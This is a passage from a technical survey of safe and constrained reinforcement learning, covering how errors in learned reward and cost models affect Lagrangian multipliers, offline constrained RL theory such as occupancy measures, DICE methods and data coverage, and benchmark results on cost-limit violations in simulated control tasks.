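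These changes are much smaller than the theory allows, and the 9.1% at N = 1 comes from the filter, before any selection for reward. Selecting among 256 responses also differs from training a policy with a multiplier. But the experiment shows that the effect of an error in the safety model can depend on the reward, which neither theorem about λ includes directly.

Wachi and colleagues also derive a bound that applies to any policy whose responses all pass the filter. Let κ be the unsafe share among the reference policy's passing responses, and let χ² be the new policy's divergence from the distribution of those responses. The new policy's unsafe share differs from κ by at most

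√(χ² · κ(1 − κ))

This bound has the same form as the tighter bound for λ, because κ(1 − κ) is the variance of a variable that is 1 for unsafe responses and 0 for safe ones. If κ is 2.5% and χ² is 1, the unsafe share can be as high as 18%. Limiting χ² limits how much the errors grow, but it can't bring the unsafe share to zero if the filter already lets some harmful responses through.

The paper's method limits χ² by choosing among the passing responses with probabilities that rise gradually with reward. When the Safe RLHF reward model ranked the responses, this method stayed closer to the filter's basic error rate than taking the highest-reward response did. With Skywork it did worse, with 8.7% of results unsafe instead of 6.8%, because strongly favouring the responses Skywork scored highest happened to improve safety.

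### Retraining the score models

If the score models are inaccurate on the trained policy's outputs, the obvious remedy is to label some of those outputs and retrain the score models. Wolf and colleagues tested this for a reward model over four rounds. In each round, they sampled the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, labelled the response pairs, retrained the reward model, and trained a policy against it. The policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the pairs in place of human annotators.

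In the first round, the policy's score under the larger model collapsed once its KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model kept a positive score at high divergence. The gap between the learned and "true" scores narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

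The best results came from training the reward model on data from all rounds and restarting the policy from the original model each time. Part of that gain probably comes from having more data. But using only the latest round's data, which is no more than the first round had, also gave much better results than a single round. This suggests that fresh responses help even without more data.

Starting each round from the previous policy worked badly, because a policy that had already exploited the reward model often failed to recover even after the reward model improved. A developer who finds a policy exploiting a safety model may therefore do better to restart from the reference policy than to continue training. However, the experiment measured general response quality. Safety models may not improve as quickly, since the most serious failures are rare and may not appear in a small fresh sample.

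*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to train the reward model on the trained policy's responses. It proves that, under certain local conditions, a policy update that raises the learned reward also produces responses that are hard for the current reward model to judge. These responses are useful training examples because the reward model is most likely to be wrong about them.

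Some methods update the score model throughout training. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating a reward model and updating the policy, with a simulator choosing between responses. This worked better than either training on a fixed dataset or updating the policy directly from fresh choices without a reward model. Even with fresh data, earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed, and preventing this required a change to the policy update. For control tasks, Li and colleagues first train the cost model on an existing dataset, then update it with a smaller number of new labels while the policy trains.

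When a method computes λ in advance, retraining the safety model means it needs more than one policy training run, because the developer must train a policy before collecting its responses. The old λ also becomes wrong. Recomputing it takes little compute, since the new safety model can rescore the stored reference responses, but the change in λ can be large.

Suppose the limit in the three-response example is 0.2, which is achievable even with the refusal's true score of 0.4. With the original learned scores, the search returns a λ of about 1.30, and the trained policy's true average safety is −0.06, which is 0.26 below the limit. After retraining corrects the refusal's score, the search returns a λ of about 3.50. λ has to be much larger because choosing a refusal over a partial answer loses as much reward as before but now gains only 0.4 of safety.

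## Theory for tasks with many steps

The results so far treat each response as a single decision with no effect on the next prompt. In control tasks such as driving, each action also changes the state, the situation in which the agent chooses its next action. A new policy can therefore behave differently in familiar states and also reach states that are missing from the data. For example, records from a car that always drove slowly don't show what braking does at high speed, which matters for a faster policy. In these tasks, the safety constraint is a limit on average cost.

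### How importance weights multiply

Suppose an agent has two actions at every step. The old policy picks each with probability 0.5, and the new policy picks the first with probability 0.75. At each step, the ratio of the new policy's probability for the chosen action to the old policy's is 1.5 or 0.5. The importance weight of a complete run is the product of these ratios.

| | 10 steps | 50 steps |
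|---|---|---|
| Largest possible weight | 58 | 640 million |
| Weight of a run that uses both actions equally often | 0.24 | 0.0008 |
| Average squared weight (1 + χ²) | 9.3 | 70,000 |
| Runs needed under the exp(KL) rule | 4 | 690 |

For the same policy change at each step, the formula gives about 107 effective samples from 1,000 recorded runs of a 10-step task, but only 0.014 if the task has 50 steps. With 50 steps, the estimate would depend on a few runs at most.

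Weighting complete runs is often unnecessary because the cost of a step depends only on its state and action. A developer needs to know only how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. If the actions in this example had no effect on later states, the ratio between the two policies' frequencies would never exceed 1.5, however long the task.

At the other extreme, *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) uses a combination lock to show how learning can fail. Only one sequence of actions reaches the final state. A policy that guesses between two actions at each step opens a 10-step lock about once in 1,000 runs, and a 50-step lock about once in 10¹⁵. The number of samples needed then grows exponentially with the length of the task, even for methods that never weight complete runs.

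### Occupancy measures and density ratios

The occupancy measure of a policy is the share of time it spends on each combination of state and action:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The sum runs over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, .... The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares d(s, a) add up to one. A policy's average cost is the sum of d(s, a) · c(s, a) over all states and actions, where c is the cost of a single step.

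Suppose a delivery robot starts in an open area and takes a shortcut with probability p at each step. The shortcut leads to a crowded area, where the robot stays and incurs a cost of 1 per step. With γ = 0.9, its share of time in the crowded area is 9p/(1 + 9p). The policy that produced the data takes the shortcut 2% of the time, so its average cost is 0.15. A new policy that takes it 10% of the time has an average cost of 0.47. If the limit is 0.25, the old policy meets it and the new one exceeds it by 0.22.

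Not every set of shares belongs to a real policy. The time spent in a state must match the rate at which the agent starts there or arrives from elsewhere, so for every state s′

Σₐ d(s′, a) = (1 − γ) · p₀(s′) + γ · Σ d(s, a) · T(s′ | s, a)

where p₀ gives the probability of starting in each state and T the probability that an action leads from one state to another. This is the Bellman flow constraint. It is linear in d, as are the average reward and average cost, so the best safe policy is the solution of a linear programme.

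The transition probabilities T are usually unknown, but the data contain samples of them. Let w(s, a) be the density ratio, the new policy's occupancy divided by the data's. For the robot's new policy, w is 3.1 for taking the shortcut and for being in the crowded area, and 0.57 for staying in the open. With a multiplier V(s) for the flow constraint in each state and λ for the cost limit b, the Lagrangian is

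L(w; V, λ) = (1 − γ) · E[V(s₀)] + E_data[w(s, a) · e(s, a, s′)] + λb

e(s, a, s′) = r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s)

The first average is over starting states s₀, and the second is over recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state s′. This one expression accounts for the reward, the dynamics and the limit, and a developer can estimate it without a model of the environment.

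*COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) adds a penalty of strength α on the divergence between the new policy's occupancy and the data's. This serves the same purpose as the KL penalty, but it also penalizes the policy for visiting different states from those in the data. Each optimal ratio w of the new occupancy to the data's then has an exact formula. If the divergence is KL, the formula is w = exp(e/α − 1), where e is averaged over the possible next states. This has the same exponential form as the reweighted policy π_λ for language models.

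Substituting these ratios leaves a convex minimisation over λ and V, the counterpart of minimising the dual function. V(s) makes the action probabilities in each state add up to one, as the normaliser Z_λ did, and in tasks with more than one step it also accounts for what happens later. Usual methods train a policy, a value estimate and a multiplier together, which Lee and colleagues say can be very unstable. The single minimisation avoids this. Its estimate is exact when the dynamics are deterministic, but biased when an action can lead to several states, because the data usually show only one of them.

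### Fitted Q evaluation

Le and colleagues estimate costs without density ratios. Their method, fitted Q evaluation, trains a model Q(s, a) to predict the total discounted cost that follows an action. Each recorded step supplies a target:

c(s, a) + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

Here π(s′) is the action the new policy would take in the next state, and Q is the current version of the model. The program fits a new model to these targets, recomputes the targets and repeats. Starting from zero, the predictions for the robot's crowded area are 1, 1.9, 2.71, ..., approaching 10. The predictions for the new policy's starting state approach 4.74. Multiplying by 1 − γ gives 0.47, the correct average cost.

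This procedure uses single steps, so it doesn't multiply importance weights along a run. But if the data contained no shortcuts, no training target would include what happens after one, and Q's values for shortcuts would have to be extrapolated from its predictions for other actions.

The full algorithm repeats three operations on the same fixed dataset:

1. It trains a policy for reward minus λ times cost.
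2. It estimates that policy's cost with fitted Q evaluation.
3. An online learner raises the multipliers of violated limits relative to the others, keeping their total at or below a cap B.

"Online" here means that the multipliers change from round to round, not that the agent collects new data. The algorithm stops when its estimates of the best and worst values of the Lagrangian differ by at most ω, and it returns a random mixture of all the policies it has trained. Le and colleagues prove that, with enough data and with high probability, the mixture's total discounted cost exceeds the limit by at most

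2(V̄ + ω)/B + (√γ / (1 − γ)^(3/2)) · (√β · ε + δ_K)

The sampling error ε shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded steps, and δ_K shrinks to zero as the number of fitting rounds K grows. The theorem also assumes that the model can represent every function the fitting procedure requires.

The coefficient β measures distribution shift. Any sequence of policies gives each state-action pair some probability of occurring after m steps, and dividing that probability by the pair's frequency in the data gives a ratio. β is a weighted average, over m, of the largest ratio at each m. If some policy could reach a state that never appears in the data, β is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. In the combination lock, β is finite but enormous.

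The factor in front of the bracket rises from about 30 when γ = 0.9 to about 1,000 when γ = 0.99. The highest possible total cost rises only tenfold over the same range, so the guarantee weakens as tasks get longer, even relative to that total.

As printed, the bound's first term cannot become small, because V̄ includes B times the largest safety cost of a single step. The stopping rule implies a better bound. If the cost estimates are exact, a violation of v adds Bv to the worst-case Lagrangian. The rule allows that value to be at most ω worse than the best safe policy's, so v is at most (R + ω)/B, where R is the reward the policy gains by breaking the limit. A large cap B therefore makes this part of the violation small, but it also increases the amount of data needed, which in the theorem grows with the fourth power of V̄.

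Le and colleagues also tested whether the final multipliers could be reused. They trained a simulated racing car with limits on braking and on distance from the centre of the lane. They then gave the multipliers their algorithm had found to a different batch-learning method and trained once with each set. These policies drove well by the main measure but did not meet the limits acceptably. Le and colleagues note that such single runs are sensitive to small changes in λ. Another likely reason is that the multipliers suited a mixture of policies. As the examples of ties showed, a weight that is right for a mixture can produce an unsafe single policy.

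### What the data must cover

The usual measure of coverage for a single policy is its largest density ratio, called the concentrability coefficient. It is 3.1 for the robot policy that takes the shortcut 10% of the time and 5.9 for the one that always takes it. If the data contained no shortcuts, the coefficient would be infinite for both policies and 1 for a policy that never takes the shortcut. Full coverage requires the coefficient to be finite for every policy, while partial coverage requires this only for an optimal safe policy.

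Zhang, Peng and colleagues argue in *Safe and Efficient* (2024, by a different group from the one that studied the parametrisation gap) that full coverage is unacceptable in safety work, because someone would have to collect data from every dangerous state that a dangerous policy could reach. Ko, Tewari and Hong explain in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) why many methods need full coverage anyway. Each update of λ requires the cost of the current policy, and intermediate policies may visit states that the data don't cover, even if the final policy would not.

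Density-ratio methods can avoid this by considering only ratios below a fixed ceiling, which keeps every candidate close to the data. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, POCC, does this. It also allows the estimated flow to be slightly inconsistent and the estimated cost to slightly exceed the limit, by amounts that shrink as 1/√n. Without this allowance, sampling noise could make the best safe policy look unsafe and exclude it from the search. The allowance also lets in slightly unsafe policies, so the algorithm guarantees only that any violation is small.

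The table compares how the violation bounds depend on the data, leaving out constants, logarithms and optimisation error. The first bound applies to total discounted cost and the other two to average cost.

| Method | What the data must cover | Sampling part of the bound | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Whatever any sequence of policies could reach | √β · V̄² / ((1 − γ)^(3/2) · √n) | A model that can represent every fitting step |
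| Zhang and colleagues (POCC) | What an optimal safe policy visits | W / ((1 − γ) · √n) | Knowledge of the data-collecting policy and an extra class of functions |
| Ko and colleagues (PDOCRL) | What an optimal safe policy visits | C · (1/φ + 1/(1 − γ)) / √n | A model that can represent the values of every candidate policy |

W and C are upper bounds on the density ratio, and φ is the margin by which some policy satisfies every limit. According to Ko and colleagues, two other recent methods fall between these. PDCA needs full coverage, while WSAC needs only partial coverage but depends on a reference policy. Both involve an optimisation that is generally intractable.

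These bounds are more useful for showing how the violation scales than for predicting its size. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9, W is 5 and the logarithm in POCC's bound is 10, which allows only a small set of candidates. The sampling part of the bound is then about 1,340/√n, where n is the number of recorded steps. With a million steps, it allows a violation of 1.34, although no average cost can exceed 1. Guaranteeing a violation below 0.1 would take about 180 million steps.

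### Turning density ratios into a policy

A density ratio w must be converted into a policy before an agent can use it. If the developer knows how often each state-action pair appears in the data, they can multiply that frequency by w to get the new occupancy, then divide by the total for each state to get the action probabilities. Otherwise, the usual approach is weighted behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, each weighted by w.

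Ko and colleagues' Proposition 1 shows that cloning can fail on a finite sample even when the ratios contain enough information to find the best policy. Their example has one step, two equally likely states and two actions, and the data contain all four combinations equally often. In the first state the action doesn't matter. In the second, only one action earns a reward. There are two candidate policies:

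- The good policy always takes the rewarded action in the second state and usually takes action 1 in the first.
- The bad policy takes the rewarded action only one time in seven and usually takes action 0 in the first state.

The estimated ratios are right in the second state, but in the first they put nearly all their weight on action 0. Normalising these ratios with the true data frequencies gives an optimal policy, and cloning with unlimited data also picks the good policy. With a finite sample, cloning picks the bad policy whenever the data contain more cases of action 0 in the first state than of the rewarded action in the second. The example uses slightly different ratios for each sample size, so that this happens with probability at least 1/4 at any size. The average reward then falls from 0.5 to about 0.07.

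The example is contrived, since a policy class that could choose separately in each state would avoid the problem. But neural networks also share parameters between states, so errors in unimportant states can affect important ones. The proposition is about reward, but if the rewarded action were the safe one, the same mistake would violate a safety limit.

A second problem is that, even without sampling error, the Lagrangian can have a spurious saddle point, a solution that passes the test for an optimum although its policy is bad. In another example by Ko and colleagues, an agent can turn left and earn 1 at every later step, or turn right and then left and earn 2 at every step after that. With γ = 0.5, the two routes have the same value at the start. A policy that turns right twice earns nothing, yet it passes the test. The value estimates are calculated as if the agent will act well after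 the first right turn, and the occupancy measure covers only the left route, so neither reflects the second right turn.

Ko and colleagues rule out such solutions by making the strong assumption that the value model can represent how every candidate policy actually performs, not just the optimal one. Their algorithm, PDOCRL, also avoids cloning by making the policy a variable in the Lagrangian, alongside the density ratio. They prove that, with high probability, its reward is at most ε below the best safe policy's and its average misses each limit by at most ε. In the notation of the table, ε is proportional to C · (1/φ + 1/(1 − γ)) / √n. If the ceiling C doubles, the same guarantee requires four times as much data.

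The proof allows multipliers up to 1 + 1/φ, while the optimal multipliers add up to at most 1/φ. Optimal multipliers bound the reward gained per unit of violation, so a policy that violates a limit by v can gain at most v/φ in reward. At the highest allowed multiplier, the penalty is v + v/φ, so the policy loses at least v overall. Any policy whose reward minus penalty is within ε of the optimum therefore violates the limit by at most ε.

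PDOCRL returns a policy chosen at random from all its training rounds, so its guarantee holds only on average over that choice, as with the mixtures described earlier. In Ko and colleagues' tests, PDOCRL's average cost was 0.30 times the limit, while a version that extracted its policy from density ratios averaged 1.96 times the limit.

### Why cost errors matter more than reward errors

Lee and colleagues point out that training can tolerate errors in estimated rewards if the better actions still rank higher. If every estimate of average reward is 0.1 too low, the best policy and the right λ stay the same. The same error in estimated costs can matter because the algorithm compares costs with a fixed limit.

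*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes how λ moves in the wrong direction when the estimated cost falls on the wrong side of the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.25 and the true cost is 0.30, but the estimate is 0.20. The algorithm then lowers λ when it should raise it, so the next policy gives safety less weight than the current one, which was already unsafe. Overestimating the cost makes a safe policy more cautious.

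If the error stays constant, the process still settles. λ stops falling when the estimated cost reaches 0.25. The true cost is then 0.35, so the final violation equals the error. The result is worse when the estimate does not change as the policy changes.

Some methods that had achieved state-of-the-art rewards stabilise training by ignoring the part of the gradient that passes through the value of the next state. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) proves that this breaks the flow constraint. In the version it analyses, the ratios correct how often the new policy takes each action in a given state, but not how often it visits the state. Weighted cloning still works, because it compares only actions within the same state, but the cost estimate becomes invalid.

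In the robot example, both policies behave identically once in the crowded area, so the action ratio there is 1. The estimated cost is therefore the data's average, 0.15, whichever policy the developer evaluates. This is below the limit of 0.25, so λ falls to zero. If the shortcut saves enough time, the policy then always takes it and has a true cost of 0.90.

Kim and colleagues fix this by solving a second convex problem for the missing state ratios and multiplying them by the ratios already estimated. They tested the fix by estimating total rewards on three simulated robots. Each version uses the same ratios for rewards as it would for cost. The table shows the root-mean-square error.

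| Ratios used | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 90.6 | 87.6 | 111.6 |
| Actions and states | 20.7 | 26.4 | 9.2 |

The errors are much smaller but not zero, and the repaired method also has to train an additional model.

Cost estimates also tend to be too low. Wu and colleagues explain that a policy trained to lower its estimated cost favours actions whose costs the model underestimates, just as safety training favours responses whose safety a score model overestimates. Suppose ten actions each have a true cost of 1, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The lowest of the ten estimates averages about 0.69. In a long task, this estimate becomes part of the target for the preceding step, so the errors accumulate. With γ = 0.9 and the same error at every step, the estimated total would be about 6.9 instead of 10.

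Wu and colleagues found severe underestimation and frequent violations in a standard method, even though their agent learns from old data while continuing to collect new data, which can eventually reveal such errors. An agent that learns only from a fixed dataset cannot correct them this way.

### Pessimistic cost estimates

The common remedy is pessimism, or raising the estimated cost where data are sparse. Wu and colleagues train several cost models from different random starting points and use their mean plus k standard deviations. If three models predict 0.18, 0.22 and 0.26, the mean is 0.22, which meets a limit of 0.25. With k = 2, the pessimistic estimate is about 0.285, which exceeds the limit, so λ rises instead of falling. But because the models are trained on the same data, they can all make the same mistake, in which case their standard deviation is small and adds almost nothing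 to the estimate.

Constraints penalised Q-learning (CPQ) applies pessimism to individual actions. According to Zhang and colleagues, it overestimates the cost of actions unlike those in the data and updates its reward estimates using only actions it estimates to be safe. CPQ therefore treats unfamiliar actions as dangerous, and their possible reward does not make the policy more likely to choose them, so the policy stays with familiar actions even when an unfamiliar one would be harmless and earn more.

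COptiDICE instead raises the estimated cost of the whole policy. It reweights the recorded steps to maximize the policy's estimated cost, while keeping the KL divergence from the original data below a chosen radius and satisfying the flow constraint. It then adjusts λ using this upper bound rather than the ordinary estimate.

A simplified calculation without the flow constraint shows the effect. Suppose a fifth of the recorded steps have a cost of 1, the rest have none, and every density ratio is 1. The ordinary estimate is 0.20, and a radius of 0.01 gives an upper bound of about 0.26. Now suppose only a fifteenth of the steps have a cost, but each of those steps has a density ratio of 3. The ordinary estimate is still 0.20, but the upper bound is about 0.31. The bound is higher because the estimate now depends on fewer steps with larger weights, as happens when a policy moves away from its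 data.

In CoinDICE, a related method, a suitable radius makes this bound an approximate confidence limit. For 95% confidence, the radius is about 3.84 divided by the number of samples, or 0.01 for 384 samples. COptiDICE takes its estimated density ratios as given and lets the developer choose the radius, so the same confidence level doesn't automatically apply. If the ratios are wrong, the upper bound can still be too low.

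Methods that penalise distance from the data still need a pessimistic estimate of cost. Lee and colleagues tested this on thousands of small random tasks with a cost limit of 0.1. When the data came from a policy with an average cost of 0.11, every method without a pessimistic cost estimate violated the limit, including COptiDICE without its upper bound, because these methods stayed close to a policy that was already unsafe. COptiDICE with the upper bound generally met the limit.

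Pessimism reduces reward because it tightens the limit in practice. If it adds 0.06 to the estimated cost, a policy has to meet a limit of 0.19 instead of 0.25. By the property of the multiplier that Boyd and Vandenberghe describe, the tighter limit reduces reward by at least 0.06λ, or 0.12 if λ is 2 at the original limit, and possibly by much more. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the loss was clearest with very small datasets. Wu and colleagues reduce the loss by keeping the policy in a small region while it gathers more data there, which brings the cost models' estimates closer together and shrinks the added margin. A developer with a fixed dataset can't gather more data, so the margin doesn't shrink.

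Reweighting can't account for anything missing from the data, so if no recorded run includes a collision, even a large radius won't reveal the risk of one. CPQ's penalty on unfamiliar actions offers some protection, but only if the action that leads to the collision looks unfamiliar. A car that brakes normally on an icy road may be taking a familiar action in a state that the data never included.

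## Violations measured in simulated control tasks

The theoretical bounds for multi-step tasks are too loose to predict the size of a violation, so researchers train policies on fixed data and then run them in a simulator. The simulator records the true cost of every step, so measuring the violation doesn't require a score model. In most of these experiments, λ changes during training in response to costs estimated from the data. A few experiments hold λ fixed, which is closer to computing a weight in advance.

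### The DSRL benchmark

Most comparisons use DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a benchmark that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It has more than 75,000 recorded runs of 38 tasks in three simulators. In Safety-Gymnasium, simple robots reach goals, push objects or move fast while avoiding hazards or obeying a speed limit. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, a ball, car, drone or walking robot called an ant runs down a corridor or circles inside a boundary. MetaDrive simulates driving in road traffic and treats collisions, leaving the road and speeding as unsafe.

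The runs come from many safe policies, which Liu and colleagues trained in the simulators under a range of cost limits. They then removed runs that duplicated the total reward and cost of others. The data therefore cover both cautious and reckless behaviour, which records from a single policy often would not.

The benchmark reports normalised cost, which is a policy's average cost per episode divided by the limit. A cost of 30 under a limit of 20 gives 1.5, and any value above 1 is a violation. Liu and colleagues set limits of 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two simulators. They trained with three random seeds for each limit and ran each policy for 20 episodes. Their main results average the normalised cost over all three limits.

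### How often policies exceeded the limit

Two of the tested methods, BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, add a multiplier, λ, to existing offline algorithms that keep the policy close to the recorded actions. A controller raises λ when the estimated cost exceeds the limit. COptiDICE also solves for a multiplier, while CPQ treats unfamiliar actions as costly. CDT, the constrained decision transformer, predicts actions from a requested reward and cost. BC-All imitates every recorded run, and BC-Safe imitates only the runs that met the limit. The table counts the tasks in which each method's average normalised cost exceeded 1.

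| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (21 tasks) | Bullet (8) | MetaDrive (9) | All (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 15 | 7 | 9 | 31 |
| BCQ-Lag | 15 | 7 | 8 | 30 |
| COptiDICE | 15 | 6 | 9 | 30 |
| BEAR-Lag | 17 | 7 | 0 | 24 |
| CPQ | 14 | 4 | 0 | 18 |
| CDT | 12 | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| BC-Safe | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE broke the limit in almost as many tasks as BC-All, which does not account for it. Many of the violations were large. BCQ-Lag averaged 3.3 times the limit in Safety-Gymnasium and reached 18 times the limit in one running task.

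BEAR-Lag and CPQ got their zeros in MetaDrive because their cars stayed safe by hardly doing the task. On a scale where 0 is the lowest recorded reward for a task and 1 is the highest, BEAR-Lag averaged 0.02 and CPQ averaged −0.06.

These counts probably make the algorithms look safer than they would be for a developer who has only a dataset. Liu and colleagues wanted to measure each method's best performance, so they tuned the settings by running policies in the simulator, which such a developer can't do.

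### Stricter limits

In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) ran the eight Bullet tasks with a limit of 5, again with three seeds and 20 episodes per policy. The results for the methods both groups tested compare as follows.

| Method | Tasks over the limit (average of limits 10, 20 and 40) | Tasks over the limit (limit 5) | Mean normalised cost (limits 10, 20 and 40) | Mean normalised cost (limit 5) |
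|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAR-Lag | 7 | 7 | 3.80 | 14.54 |
| COptiDICE | 6 | 7 | 2.55 | 8.80 |
| CDT | 3 | 6 | 1.04 | 2.07 |
| CPQ | 4 | 3 | 1.12 | 0.83 |
| BC-Safe | 2 | 7 | 0.82 | 2.03 |

COptiDICE seems to have produced nearly the same policies whatever the limit. If a policy's raw cost were the same under limits of 10, 20 and 40, its average normalised cost would be 0.058 times that raw cost. Dividing Liu and colleagues' normalised costs by 0.058 gives raw costs of about 54 in CarCircle and 86 in AntCircle. Under the limit of 5, Chemingui and colleagues measured 54 and 87. In the other six tasks, the two sets of raw costs agree to within about 12%. COptiDICE's normalised cost therefore rose under the stricter limit mainly because a similar raw cost was divided by a smaller number. COptiDICE did much worse here than in Lee and colleagues' small random tasks, where its upper bound on cost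 generally kept policies within the limit.

Three newer methods did better than most of these. CCAC, which takes the cost limit as an input to the policy, exceeded it in four of the eight tasks. CAPS, which switches between several trained policies to suit the limit, and FISOR, which generates actions with a diffusion model and aims for zero cost, each exceeded it in two. Only O3SRL, Chemingui and colleagues' own method, had an average cost within the limit in all eight.

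Averages over three seeds can hide a single very unsafe policy. The sample standard deviation of three non-negative numbers is at most √3 times their mean, and it reaches that maximum only when two of them are zero. CCAC's mean cost in BallCircle is 10.19 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 17.65, which is exactly that maximum. Two of its policies therefore had zero cost, and the third had a cost about 31 times the limit. O3SRL's result in DroneRun, a mean of 0.68 with a standard deviation of 1.18, shows the same pattern. One of its three policies had a cost about twice the limit, although the task counts as a success. The policies in each group differed only in their random seed, so a developer who trained just one could have got either outcome.

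Recent papers still use strict cost limits. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) tests with a limit of 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 in the other two simulators. It notes that the benchmark checks average cost per episode, not safety in every state. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires an expected cost of zero. Under that rule, safe runs can't offset unsafe ones, because costs can't be negative.

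### O3SRL and fixed weights

O3SRL chooses λ from a short list, by default five values between 0 and 5. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the results:

1. The program draws a λ from the list according to its current probabilities.
2. It replaces the reward of each recorded step with r − λ(c − (1 − γ)b), where b is the cost limit.
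3. It takes ten training steps with an ordinary offline algorithm.
4. It shifts probability towards values of λ under which the policy has a low estimated value.

The last step follows from the dual function, since the right multiplier gives the lowest maximum. Chemingui and colleagues prove that the average of all the policies approaches the solution of the constrained problem, with an error that depends on the offline algorithm, the number of rounds and the spacing of the list. But the version they tested returns only the last policy and doesn't train to convergence in each round, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also assumes that the estimated values are right on average, which may not hold after the policy shifts.

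Whether O3SRL stays within the cost limit depends on its settings. When the largest λ on the list was 2 instead of 5, O3SRL exceeded the limit of 5 in five of the eight tasks, and its cost in DroneCircle was 13 times the limit. When λ changed every 100 training steps instead of every ten, the cost was 3.7 times the limit in DroneRun and 4.9 times in DroneCircle. Spacing the five λ values evenly raised the cost in DroneRun to almost twice the limit. Chemingui and colleagues measured these costs in simulation, but a developer working offline would have to choose the settings without them. In seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 10, O3SRL exceeded the limit once, by 31%, while CAPS exceeded it in two tasks and FISOR and CCAC in three each.

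In another experiment, policies were trained in DroneCircle with λ fixed at each value on the list. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to using a weight chosen before training. The table gives the raw costs. The lowest and highest values of λ are always 0 and 5, and the values between them are smaller when the limit is looser.

| Weight | Limit 5 | Limit 20 | Limit 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
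| Lowest (λ = 0) | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| Second | 83 | 87 | 88 |
| Third | 12 | 56 | 75 |
| Fourth | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Highest (λ = 5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| O3SRL | 1 | 7 | 34 |

Every fixed weight tested either broke the limit by at least 88% or used less than a tenth of the allowed cost. Under the limit of 40, cost falls from 75 to 3 between neighbouring values of λ, so a modest error in λ could turn a safe policy into a very unsafe one. Testing more closely spaced values might reveal a suitable one. The experiment shows how accurate an estimate of λ would need to be in this task, but it doesn't test whether offline estimates are that accurate, because nobody calculated these weights from the data.

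Choosing too high a weight reduced reward only slightly under the strict limit. The best safe fixed weight earned a normalised reward of 0.47, compared with 0.49 for O3SRL. Under the limit of 40, the gap was wider, with rewards of 0.52 and 0.65 respectively.

### The multiplier mismatch

*Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) studies Marvel, a method that trains a policy on fixed data and then improves it in the simulator. In BallCircle, with a limit of 20, BEAR-Lag's multiplier was about 1,500 after offline training, but SAC-Lag, the online algorithm they used next, needed only about 0.65. Chen and colleagues call this the "Lagrange multiplier mismatch" and conclude that offline methods can't accurately estimate a multiplier that matches the policy's cost.

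The practical warning is sound, since starting the online algorithm at 1,500 would make it ignore reward almost completely. But 1,500 is too large to be just a poor estimate of the right multiplier. If λ is the reward lost per unit of cost removed, then at a cost limit of 20 it can't exceed the difference in reward between the best safe policy and a policy with no cost, divided by 20. One tested policy had a reward of 55 and no cost, so a λ of 1,500 would require the best safe policy to have a reward of about 30,000. The highest reported reward within the limit is 621, which would make λ at most about 28. Different scaling of rewards and costs inside the two programs could change these numbers, but only extreme scaling would explain a multiplier of 1,500.

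A more likely explanation is that λ kept growing, as it does for as long as the estimated cost stays above the limit. Liu and colleagues' controller for BEAR-Lag adds 0.003 times the excess at every step. If the estimated cost stayed 5 above the limit for 100,000 steps, this part of the controller alone would bring λ to 1,500. Chen and colleagues don't give the corresponding settings for their BEAR-Lag runs, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that such a value may depend more on the length of training than on how much reward must be given up for safety.

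The offline policy's behaviour fits this explanation. Its true cost was 19, within the limit, so with accurate cost estimates λ would not have kept rising by then. A policy that maximised reward minus 1,500 times cost would also have avoided nearly all cost, but this one came close to the limit and earned a reward of 394. Either BEAR-Lag's restriction to familiar actions or its inaccurate cost estimates must have kept λ from controlling the policy as it should in a Lagrangian method.

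The two algorithms' correct multipliers would differ even with perfect estimates, because BEAR-Lag keeps the policy close to the recorded actions while SAC-Lag rewards it for acting randomly. The mismatch is therefore good evidence against copying λ from one algorithm to another, but weak evidence about methods such as MoCAN, which find λ by minimising a dual function and then train the policy for the same objective.

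### What causes the violations

Chen and colleagues tested policies trained offline against a cost limit of 20. CPQ's policies exceeded it in two of the six tasks in the main comparison, with costs of 72 in CarRun and 39 in AntCircle. Their costs in the other four tasks were between 3 and 17. CDT exceeded the limit in four of the six tasks, with costs between 24 and 55.

In DSRL's CarRun data, no run has a cost above 40. Yet with a cost limit of 5, Chemingui and colleagues measured average costs of about 151 for BEAR-Lag and 123 for CCAC, so these policies must have behaved in ways that the data don't contain. BC-Safe provides cleaner evidence because it uses neither a multiplier nor a cost estimate and learns only from runs that met the limit. It still exceeded the limit of 5 in seven of eight tasks. Small imitation errors can take a policy into states that don't appear in the safe runs,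 where it has no examples of how to recover. A low limit also leaves fewer safe runs to learn from.

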